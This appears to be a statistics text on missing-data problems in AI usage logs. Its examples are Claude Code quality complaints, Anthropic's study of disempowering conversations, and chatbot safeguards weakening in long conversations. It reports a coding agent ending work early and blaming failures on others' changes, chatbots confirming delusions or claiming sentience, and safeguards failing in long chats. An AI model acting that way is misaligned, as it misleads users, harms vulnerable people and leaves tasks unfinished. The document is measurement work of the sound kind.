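The analysis includes data from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. Vanik's hook searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation". If it found one, it made the agent keep working. It recorded 173 violations from March 8 to March 25, and none before March 8.

Vanik gives no date for the script's creation. According to the text, it "was unnecessary during the good period" and each phrase in it was a response to a specific incident. So the script probably did not exist for most of the time before March 8. If it didn't, its count of zero for that period is a missing value and can't serve as a baseline. The list of phrases also grew as incidents occurred, which gave later messages more chances to match.

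Because the script only searches text, Vanik could have run the final list of phrases over the stored messages from February and got a real count. The totals also need checking, because the daily counts add up to 176 but the category counts add up to 149.

Some matches may also have been accurate statements. The largest category, with 73 matches, includes messages in which the agent said a failure was "not caused by my changes". The script counts every such message as an evasion, but with ten agents working on related code, the claim would sometimes have been true.

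### Anthropic's two accounts

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied on the GitHub issue that redaction changed only how the reasoning was displayed. He confirmed two other changes that did affect the reasoning. On February 9, after the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code adopted adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides how long to reason instead of working within a fixed budget. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort, the setting that trades reasoning for speed, from high to medium.

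Anthropic's postmortem *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced the complaints to three changes. The first is the lower effort setting, which the postmortem dates to March 4. The one-day difference doesn't matter for weekly averages, but an analyst who splits the logs by day should exclude both dates.

The second change, made on March 26, was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code keep clearing it on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier edits. The third change, made on April 16, added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages.

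| Change | In effect | Could it explain complaints in early March? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reasoning | From February 9 | Yes |
| Lower default effort | March 3 or 4 to April 7 | Yes |
| Reasoning text hidden | Phased in March 5 to 12 | Only if it did more than alter the display |
| Bug that cleared earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | No |
| Limit on message length | April 16 to 20 | No |

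Only one of the postmortem's three causes, the effort setting, came early enough to explain the complaints of early March, and none came early enough to explain the decline in February. Adaptive reasoning was introduced early enough, but the postmortem doesn't list it. The launch of Opus 4.6 in February is another possible cause, because Vanik's good period began before the launch and so included at least two model versions. The log should record which model answered each request, so an obvious first step would be to compare versions within the same project.

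The timing of the lower effort setting fits the decline, and Anthropic says that most users kept the new default and that users soon reported a less intelligent agent. But Vanik's logs give this explanation little direct support. Estimated reasoning per block rose from about 560 characters in the first days of March to about 600 after March 12, when lower effort should have reduced it. Vanik may have set the effort by hand, or harder tasks may have offset the change. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the effort setting for each request.

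The bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs. User interruptions rose again around then, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, but the period with the higher rate starts on March 24, two days before the bug. Anthropic also found that a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so it may never have affected Vanik.

Timestamps could help show whether the bug was responsible, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If it was, the agent's forgetfulness should have increased after March 26 much more in those sessions than in sessions without a break. A general decline would show up in both kinds of session.

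The postmortem may not list every cause. Reddit users also suggested that Claude Code was handing more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and the postmortem doesn't address this possibility (InfoQ, 2026). In Vanik's March logs, 26% of requests came from agents that another agent had started. If the model name is on record for each of these requests, the suggestion would be easy to check.

Complaints alone are an unreliable guide to any of these dates. Anthropic says that its API, the direct connection that other companies' products use, was not affected. But Peter_Jaeger's post *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, on the forum of a different coding tool, Cursor, complained of buggy code and unfinished plans. Either the model had a problem that is missing from the postmortem, or some users would have complained anyway. Comparing complaint rates among Claude Code users and API users before and after each change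 would help measure the background rate of complaints.

Anger at the company can also affect measures of user frustration. Fortune reported after the postmortem that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier response. In Vanik's analysis, the share of prompts containing frustrated language rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, and a user who believes a company is hiding something may write more angrily about the same mistake.

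### Testing one line of the prompt

Anthropic had better evidence than a date for the effect of the limit on message length. It ran an ablation, removing individual lines from the system prompt and measuring how the model's results changed on the same test tasks. Nothing else differed between the runs, so neither a new model version nor a change in users' work could explain a difference.

One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. Several weeks of testing before release had found no problem because they used a narrower set of evaluations.

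The postmortem doesn't give a margin of error or the number of tasks. If the 3% means a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 tasks in each group by the standard formula, though using the same tasks in both would reduce this. Anthropic also ran several evaluations. If it ran 20 and there was no real effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one crossed the usual 5% threshold. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes a fluke less likely.

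The test measured the line's effect when combined with the rest of the prompt. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality together with other prompt changes, so it might do less harm in a different prompt. The 3% also can't be used to work out how many of the complaints the line caused. The line was in use for only four days, after most of the trouble had already been reported.

### Why redaction looked responsible

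Software companies often release several changes within a few days. A decline that begins at about that time will coincide with all of them, and people tend to blame the most noticeable one. Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box and, according to its spokesperson, in the changelog, but users could easily overlook both. Anyone who opened a log, however, could see that the reasoning was no longer there, and without it, checking whether the agent was still reasoning as much as before was harder.

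If redaction is rolled out fully within a week, it will also be correlated with anything else that differs between the periods before and after the rollout, including Vanik's larger number of sessions.

To separate the effect of redaction from the effects of the other changes, an analyst needs cases in which only redaction varied, and the rollout week may contain some. On March 7, a quarter of the blocks were redacted, and the lower default effort setting had been in place for three or four days. Comparing reads per edit in redacted and unredacted sessions that day would hold the date and the default effort constant. If Anthropic randomly chose which sessions to redact first, the comparison would be close to an experiment. But if it started with people who had installed the latest version of Claude Code, other new features could explain any difference.

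Users could also have run an experiment. Claude Code let them choose the effort level, and Cherny pointed out a setting that restored the summaries. Vanik could have randomly assigned each new session to high or medium effort and, separately, to visible or hidden reasoning, while keeping the number of parallel sessions constant.

Detecting a difference as large as the one between 5.8% and 9.8% of prompts showing frustration would take about 700 prompts per group by the standard formula. If each session has 28 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises to about 2,600 per group, or 5,200 in total. Vanik could have collected that many in about a month at the usual rate, since every session would count toward both comparisons.

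Such an experiment could also detect whether redaction makes the work worse without changing the model's reasoning, a possibility that Cherny's reply doesn't rule out. This could happen because a user who can't see a bad plan may not interrupt until the agent has carried it out.

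## Records missing not at random: trends in user feedback at Anthropic

Companies lose whole records as well as single fields. They delete most conversations after a while but may keep rated ones longer. If a harmful reply makes a user more or less likely to rate the conversation, the data are missing not at random.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, faced this problem when they studied how often Claude might undermine people's ability to think and act for themselves. They measured the current rate with a random sample from a single week. For the trend over the previous year, they had only conversations that users had rated. The rate in those conversations rose, and the rise steepened at about the time Anthropic released new models, but the same pattern could appear if users had changed which conversations they rated.

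### One week of random conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers graded the potential for each kind of harm instead of the harm itself. Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe potential for reality distortion, and a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life would count as severe potential for action distortion.

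The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
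| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The study also graded user vulnerability, meaning signs that someone is in crisis or under heavy strain. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

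### A year of rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled about 42,857 rated conversations for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November, or 563,612 in all.

The paper plots the rise but does not state its overall size. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated conversations. By November 2025, mild reality distortion potential had reached about 5% and moderate vulnerability about 4%. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% in August, then fell partway back.

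Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them or any other model. They note that it built up over several months, whereas a release alone should have caused a sudden jump. They suggest that people may have become more comfortable telling Claude about personal troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models may also have left fewer basic failures to complain about, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the ratings.

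The gradual rise is weak evidence in the models' favour, because users can take months to switch to a new version. Comparing old and new models within the same month would be more informative, although users who stay with an old model may differ from those who switch.

The growth in vulnerability is better evidence that the mix of rated conversations changed. Vulnerability rose the most of the four risk factors that the study tracked, and a model release is unlikely to push many more people into crisis within months. But a warmer model could have encouraged people to disclose more.

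A shift in topics explains only part of the rise. The six riskiest topics made up a growing share of the ratings, but rates also rose within those topics. Selection within a topic could still contribute, for example if people in serious relationship trouble became more likely to leave a rating than people asking about a first date.

Monthly ratings offer a rough check on the idea that complaints about basic failures largely stopped. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the number of thumbs-up had stayed the same and only harmless complaints had disappeared, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%, and a flagged share of 3% would have become 3.3%. A much larger rise in the flagged share would need another explanation, such as fewer people bothering to praise routine coding help.

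The lay summary on the conference page for *Who's in Charge?* leaves out these doubts. It states that "disempowerment potential has increased over time" without mentioning that the evidence comes from rated conversations.

### Do users like these conversations?

Over the whole period, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, which is a worry for any company that trains models on ratings. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had written for them. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

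Timing may account for part of the difference. Flagged conversations were more common in the later months, when users rated everything more favourably. Suppose the flagged share was 2% until April 2025 and 6% from May. Then 81.1% of flagged conversations would get a thumbs-up, more than one percentage point above the overall figure, even if users rated them the same as others from the same month. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations within each month would remove this effect.

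Sharma and colleagues also checked whether topics became more popular in the months when they had more flagged conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These figures add little because the flagged share generally rose over the 14 months. It would therefore correlate positively with any topic that became more popular over that period and negatively with any that became less popular.

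### How selection alone can make a trend

Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful in both of two periods, and users always rate 1% of the harmless ones. In the earlier period they rate 2% of the harmful ones, and in the later period 4%, perhaps because a news story has made people more alert to the problem. For a million conversations in each period, the results are:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
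| Harmful conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful and rated | 200 | 400 |
| Harmless and rated | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Harmful share of rated conversations | 1.98% | 3.88% |

The measured rate nearly doubles although the model is no more harmful than before. The total number of ratings rises by only 2%, so someone watching feedback volume would probably not notice.

Let κ (kappa) be the chance that a user rates a harmful conversation divided by the chance that a user rates a harmless one. Then

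odds of harm among rated conversations = true odds of harm × κ.

In the example, κ rises from 2 to 4. Nobody knows the chance that a user rates a given conversation, so Anthropic can't reweight as Pinterest does.

Anthropic's two samples give a rough estimate of κ at the end of 2025. Mild reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 20 rated conversations in November and 1 in 60 random ones in December, which implies a κ of about 3. The same calculation for moderate vulnerability gives about 2.3. The screening model kept 21.6% of a sample of rated conversations but only 7.35% of random ones, so users were about 3.5 times as likely to rate a conversation it kept as one it filtered out.

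These estimates are rough, because the periods differ and the rated transcripts stop at the message the user rated, but they suggest that users rate troubling conversations far more often than ordinary ones. There is no matching random sample from 2024, so we can't tell whether κ changed. It could have been 3 throughout, in which case the rise was real, or it could have started near 1 and grown, which would explain at least some of the rise.

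### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who assumes nothing about users is left with a range, like the 6% to 46% in the earlier example of deleted chats. Statisticians call the ends of such a range Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Let r be the share of conversations that users rate, p the harmful share among those, and q the unknown harmful share among the rest. The true rate is

r × p + (1 − r) × q,

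and q can be anything from 0 to 1. If users rate 1% of conversations and 2% of those are harmful, the true rate lies between

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% and 0.02% + 99% = 99.02%.

The only assumption is that the labels are correct. The width of the range equals the share of unrated conversations, so collecting data for longer doesn't narrow it.

If we also assume that users are at least as likely to rate harmful conversations as harmless ones, the true rate can't exceed the rate among rated conversations, and the range shrinks to between 0.02% and 2%. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025) considers a similar one-directional assumption for pupils who don't take part in international school tests.

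The assumption is plausible for the harms in Anthropic's study, given the estimates of κ. It would be less plausible for harms that users don't notice, or are too embarrassed to share, since pressing the button sends the conversation to Anthropic.

Even this narrower range can't establish a trend. In the two-period example, the true rate lies between 0.02% and 1.98% in the earlier period and between 0.04% and 3.88% in the later one, so it could have risen or fallen.

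### Trying a range of selection odds

A sensitivity analysis asks how the answer changes as κ varies. Rearranging the formula for the odds gives

true rate = p / (p + κ × (1 − p)).

For the two periods in the example, the corrected rates are:

| Assumed κ | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98% | 3.88% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 1.98% |
| 4 | 0.50% | 1.00% |

Harm roughly doubles if κ is the same in both periods, whatever the value of κ, but stays at 1% if κ rises from 2 to 4. Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing rated conversations with general traffic but consider trends among the rated ones informative. Relying on those trends is reasonable only to the extent that κ held steady.

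An analyst can therefore report how much κ would have to change to fully explain a rise. If the flagged share went from 3% to 6%, κ would have to double, for example from 1.5 to 3. Readers can then judge whether users' habits could have shifted that much in a year. Few would believe that habits had shifted enough to explain a tenfold rise.

The analyst can set limits on each conversation's chance of being rated instead of setting a single ratio. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets unknown selection probabilities vary freely between two limits. With limits of 0.5% and 4%, κ could be anywhere from 1/8 to 8, and a 2% rate among rated conversations would mean a true rate between 0.25% and 14%.

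Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming something about the shape of the outcome's distribution, for example that it is symmetric. That could help with a continuous severity score, but not with a yes-or-no label. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) applies bounded selection probabilities to regressions as well as averages, which would suit a team that wanted to adjust for topic.

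A company can narrow the range of 0.25% to 14% because it knows how many conversations took place. The true rate equals r × p divided by the chance that a user rates a harmful conversation. If users rate 1% of all conversations, the same limits give a range of 0.5% to 4%. Sharma and colleagues sampled equal numbers of rated conversations each month, so their figures don't show how the rating rate changed, but Anthropic could add that rate.

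### Modelling why people rate

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method that estimates selection and the outcome together. Applied to ratings, it assumes that a user rates a conversation when some unseen inclination passes a threshold, and that this inclination may be correlated with the severity of harm. If both have normal distributions, the average severity among rated conversations is

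E[severity | rated] = Xβ + ρ × σ × λ(Zγ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c).

X contains the variables that predict severity, with coefficients β, and Z contains those that predict whether a conversation is rated, with coefficients γ. The correlation between the unexplained parts of inclination and severity is ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of unexplained severity. φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The analyst first uses Z to predict whether each conversation is rated, fitting this model to all conversations, then calculates λ for each rated one and includes it in the regression for severity. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients are then free of selection bias if the model is right.

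When users rate only 1% of conversations, λ is about 2.7. A ρ of 0.3 would then make rated conversations 0.8 standard deviations more severe than average, so small errors in ρ matter. Z should include a variable that affects whether users rate a conversation but not how severe it is. Otherwise, separating selection from a real effect depends entirely on the assumed curve, which no one can check for conversations without labels. The standard method also needs records of unrated conversations, and Anthropic may have deleted those from 2024.

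Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested related models on 10,232 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored. By GPT-4's scores, 62.5% were good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, then tried to recover the 62.5% figure from the simulated ratings.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
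|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 37.9% |
| Selection model with weak assumptions | 30.0% |
| Selection model told roughly how users respond | 54.8% |

Weighting by topic failed because bad answers attracted more ratings within each topic too. The weak selection model failed because it had only two numbers per topic, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones, to estimate three unknowns: the topic's quality, the chance that users rate a good answer, and the chance that they rate a bad one.

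The last model did best because it started by assuming that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Even so, its 95% interval ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. Morandi and Viswanathan say operators can get this ratio from their feedback data without quality labels, but those data give the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up, which also depends on how many answers were bad. In their simulation, a response ratio of 2.5 would produce only 1.5 thumbs-down per thumbs-up. When they made good and bad answers equally likely to attract a rating, the model's estimate was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5.

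### Variables that reveal selection

A company could create the variable that Heckman's method needs by asking for a rating in a randomly chosen half of conversations. The request is an instrument for missingness because it changes who rates but can't change a reply the user has already received. Suppose it raises the rating rate from 1% to 10%, and the harmful share among rated conversations falls from 2% to 1.5%. Because the halves were chosen at random, the fall is evidence that harm affects who rates. But without further assumptions, the harmful share of all conversations could still be anywhere from 0.15% to 90.15%.

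A shadow variable works the other way round. It is related to harm, but once harm is taken into account, it has no connection with whether the user rates. It must also be on record for every conversation. Suppose an automatic risk score is high for 60% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. With the rating rates from the later period in the example, the log would contain:

| Risk score | All conversations | Rated, harmful | Rated, harmless |
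|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55,500 | 240 | 495 |
| Low | 944,500 | 160 | 9,405 |

If each rated harmful conversation stands for *a* conversations and each rated harmless one for *b*, then

240a + 495b = 55,500 and 160a + 9,405b = 944,500.

The solution is a = 25 and b = 100, so the 400 rated harmful conversations represent 10,000, or 1% of the total, which is correct. The analyst didn't need to know any rating probability in advance.

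A small difference in how often users rate harmless high-score conversations can make the estimate badly wrong. An emotional conversation may get a high risk score and also make users more likely to rate it, whether or not the reply was harmful. If users rated 1.1% of harmless high-score conversations instead of 1%, the same equations would give a harm rate of 0.14%. If users rated 2%, the equations would give a negative number of harmful conversations. A more accurate score would make the method less sensitive to this error, but a company with such a score could simply use it on a random sample.

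Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl developed graphical tests for whether a quantity can be recovered from incomplete data. The analyst draws a causal diagram and adds a node for each variable to show whether it is observed. Suppose topic affects both harm and whether a conversation is rated, and harm has no other link to whether it is rated. The analyst can then recover the overall harm rate by taking the rate among rated conversations in each topic and averaging these rates, weighted by each topic's share of all traffic. If harm directly affects whether a conversation is rated, the overall rate cannot be recovered without a further assumption or variable.

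Such diagrams can also show what a company should record. Suppose harm affects rating only by making users complain in their next message. If the log records complaints for every conversation, the analyst can average over complaints as they would over topics. The data can contradict some diagrams, but they can't show that there is no direct arrow from harm to rating, and in Anthropic's case such an arrow is likely.

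### Following up unrated conversations

The most dependable correction is to label a random sample of the unrated conversations and use it to estimate the unknown q in the bounds. In the later period of the example, 0.97% of unrated conversations are harmful. Labelling a random 10,000 of them would put the overall rate at 1%, plus or minus 0.2 points, whereas the worst-case bounds were 99 points apart. When users rate so few conversations, this is almost the same as randomly sampling all conversations.

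The follow-up has to reach nearly all the conversations in the sample. If users had deleted 5% of them, the worst-case range for the overall rate would be about 0.95% to 5.9%, before allowing for sampling error. The company must also draw the sample before its retention period ends, so this method can't recover the rate for 2024.

### What random sampling leaves unsolved

Anthropic selected the conversations in its December sample at random instead of relying on users to choose them, so the sample had no selection bias within the traffic it covered. But the labels could still be wrong, and people could not read the sampled conversations to check them.

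Sharma and colleagues tested the grader, Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 rated conversations in English, deliberately including many that looked severe. One person assigned 350 labels across the study's seven scales. The grader matched the person's labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Labeling a moderate case severe counts as a success on the second measure. If the grader labeled one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion potential as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the measured severe rate.

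Fifty conversations are far too few to rule this out for an outcome as rare as 1 in 1,300. Even with no false alarms among 50 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be about 6%. Showing it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The test conversations also came from users who chose to rate, so selection affects the validation too. The screening model adds errors in the other direction, since it dropped about 12% of the rated conversations that the full grader would have flagged for moderate or severe potential or risk factors.

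Anthropic (2026) describes similar difficulties in a pilot that let three outside research groups study Claude conversations without reading them. Claude's answers depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and mistakes were "hard to catch". Some questions that worked on WildChat, where the researchers could read the chats, produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

Users may also notice problems that graders miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions that models wrote with and without user feedback. When a model fixed a problem only because of the feedback, model graders often preferred the version that still had the problem. Rated conversations are therefore worth reading to find new kinds of harm, although they are a poor way to measure how common those harms are.

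### What a monitoring team could defend

The best way to measure future trends is to grade a random sample of conversations every month, before they expire. The company would need to keep only the monthly totals, so it wouldn't have to store private chats for longer. It should use the same grader and instructions throughout, or run the old and new graders side by side for a month when it changes them. Each period also needs its own validation sample, because a new model's writing style could change the grader's error rates.

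For the past year's data, a team could defend worst-case bounds and a sensitivity analysis showing how far κ would have had to move to change the conclusion. Anthropic could estimate κ more precisely by grading both rated conversations and a random sample from the same week, and could repeat this each month to measure how quickly κ drifts. A Heckman model would be worth reporting too if a randomised request for ratings supported it. A shadow variable or an informed guess about response rates is harder to defend as the main estimate, because small errors in the assumptions can change the conclusion.

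Anthropic could test whether the new models contributed to the rise with a replay test like the one it used for sycophancy, comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with an earlier model on the rated conversations it still holds. The result might not apply to ordinary traffic, because users chose which conversations to rate, but both models would be tested on the same conversations.

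## Truncated records: do long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards?

A company's record of a conversation may be missing part of it, which makes it hard to check a claim that OpenAI made in August 2025, after reports of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The post gives no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages.

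OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put reliability at over 95% in long conversations selected because models were likely to fail in them. Clinicians who rated responses for the same project agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a failure rate below 5% depends heavily on how failure is defined. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

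Anthropic publishes separate scores for single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 98.6% and 86%. The multi-turn test also checks whether Claude does things like ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, so these gaps don't measure the effect of length.

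### Risk per turn

As with sycophancy and pushback, longer conversations can contain more harm simply because they contain more replies. Call one user message and the reply to it a turn, and suppose every reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply by turn *t* is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵗ,

which is 2.0% by turn 20 and 9.5% by turn 100, although no turn is more dangerous than another.

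An analyst should therefore estimate the risk per turn, which statisticians call the hazard. Write h(t) for the chance that the first harmful reply comes at turn *t*, given that none came earlier. The share of conversations still free of harm after turn *t* is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses these quantities to study how long a model keeps giving a correct answer when challenged over eight rounds. If long conversations weaken safeguards, h(t) should rise with *t*.

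But h(t) can also rise when the safeguard hasn't weakened, for example if users express suicidal thoughts more often later in conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of such thoughts. Suppose the share is 0.05% early in conversations and 0.5% later, and the model mishandles 5% of these messages throughout. The risk per turn then rises tenfold, from 0.0025% to 0.025%. Counting only the turns in which users express such thoughts would remove this effect.

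### Four ways a log cuts a conversation short

Retention limits can remove the start of a long conversation. If a company deletes messages after 30 days, a conversation that started two months ago may survive only from turn 200. An analyst who numbers the first surviving turn as 1 will mix the risk at late turns with the risk at early turns, which may hide a rise in risk as conversations get longer. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original turn numbers and counting the conversation as at risk only from turn 200, a method called delayed entry. Even then, conversations that ended before the surviving period are missing altogether, and the analyst can't tell whether a harmful reply at turn 205 was the first in its conversation.

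Most conversations end before any harmful reply occurs. They are right-censored, meaning that the log doesn't show whether one would have occurred if the conversation had continued. Leaving these conversations out would exaggerate the risk, while assuming they would have stayed safe for another hundred turns would understate it.

Graders may read only part of a transcript. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, using an automated grader that saw each message with only the three before it. Such a grader may label a reply about medicine doses harmless because it can't see that the user mentioned suicide 50 turns earlier. It could then miss more harm late in a conversation than early on, so a company needs to validate the grader on separate samples of early and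 late turns.

Privacy rules may prevent analysts from linking one person's chats. Someone with five 20-turn chats then looks like five people with short conversations. This matters more now that products carry information between chats. For example, OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. Logs could also count some turns twice when a conversation branches. When Claude ends a conversation, Anthropic lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the turns before the edit belong to both versions.

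### Estimating risk when users decide when to stop

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each conversation until its first harmful reply or its end, whichever comes first. At each turn, the analyst divides the number of first harmful replies, *d*, by the number of conversations that reached that turn without an earlier harmful reply, *n*. The estimate of S(t), the probability of no harmful reply through turn *t*, is the product of (1 − d/n) over all turns up to *t*. A conversation that ended safely at turn 30 counts in *n* for its first 30 turns and then drops out.

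This works if conversations that stop are no more or less likely to go wrong than those that continue. Scripted tests can guarantee that. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, censors every surviving run at step 20. Real users decide when to stop, and distressed users may stay longer. In that case censoring is informative, because the decision to stop is related to the risk.

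Suppose the chance of a first harmful reply in any block of 20 turns is 10% for distressed users and 1% for everyone else. After turn 20, 90% of distressed users continue but only 25% of the others do.

| | Distressed | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at the start | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| First harmful reply in turns 1–20 | 200 | 80 | 280 (2.8%) |
| Free of harm after turn 20 | 1,800 | 7,920 | 9,720 |
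| Continue past turn 20 | 1,620 | 1,980 | 3,600 |
| First harmful reply in turns 21–40 | 162 | 20 | 182 (5.1%) |

Distressed users account for 20% of conversations at the start and 45% of those that continue, so the measured risk nearly doubles even though the risk hasn't changed for distressed users or other users. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of harm by turn 40 is 7.7%, but the true chance would be 5.4% if everyone continued.

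Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights correct this the same way Pinterest corrects for uneven sampling. Each distressed conversation that continues gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each of the others that continues gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. The 182 harmful replies then represent 180 + 80 = 260 out of 9,720 conversations, or 2.7%, and the estimate for turn 40 becomes 5.4%. With real logs, the analyst estimates the chance of continuing at every turn from what the log shows so far, then divides 1 by the product of these chances to get the weight.

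Even the corrected risk falls slightly, from 2.8% to 2.7%, because more of the high-risk conversations have already had their first harmful reply. Over many turns, this decline could hide a real weakening of the safeguards. Comparing risk within each group avoids most of the problem, if the logs record which group each conversation belongs to.

The weights also require a record of everything that affects both whether a user leaves and the risk of a harmful answer. Suppose a model's answers get subtly worse before one is clearly harmful, and users who notice leave. Their conversations were the most likely to go wrong, so the ones that remain make long conversations look safer than they are. The analyst can adjust for this if users complain before leaving. If they leave silently, the later turns are missing not at random, and the analyst has to use bounds or a sensitivity analysis, as with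 user ratings.

Companies also intervene as conversations develop. ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would send some chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Late turns may come from a different model than early ones, so an analyst needs a record of each switch.

#### When harmful content makes conversations longer

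In the 19 users' logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues leave open whether these messages prolong conversations or result from their length. According to the project's page at Stanford, the rest of a conversation lasted more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. Some of the link between length and harm may therefore exist because harmful messages prolong conversations.

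*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds initial support for the idea that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. A user's distress at turn 60 may therefore be both a result of the chatbot's earlier replies and a cause of later harm. Holding distress constant removes part of the effect of those earlier replies, but ignoring it leaves confounding. Weighting can help because it uses distress to predict who stays in the conversation, without holding it constant in the final comparison.

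These logs can't give the risk per turn for ordinary users, since the researchers recruited people who had already been harmed.

### Tests that set the number of turns

In an experiment, researchers can choose the length of the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving maths problems, in over 200,000 simulated conversations. Models received each instruction either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Their performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. When the same pieces came in one message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the drop.

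Splitting an instruction across turns seems to matter more than the number of turns. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, Laban and Hayashi divided each instruction into between one and eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and finer splits made little further difference. Restating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, well below the 93.0 it scored with the full instruction.

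Later studies differ on the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, not a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance in multi-turn conversations. None of this work tested safeguards, though, and a model that loses track of a maths problem may still refuse a dangerous request.

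#### Adding earlier messages

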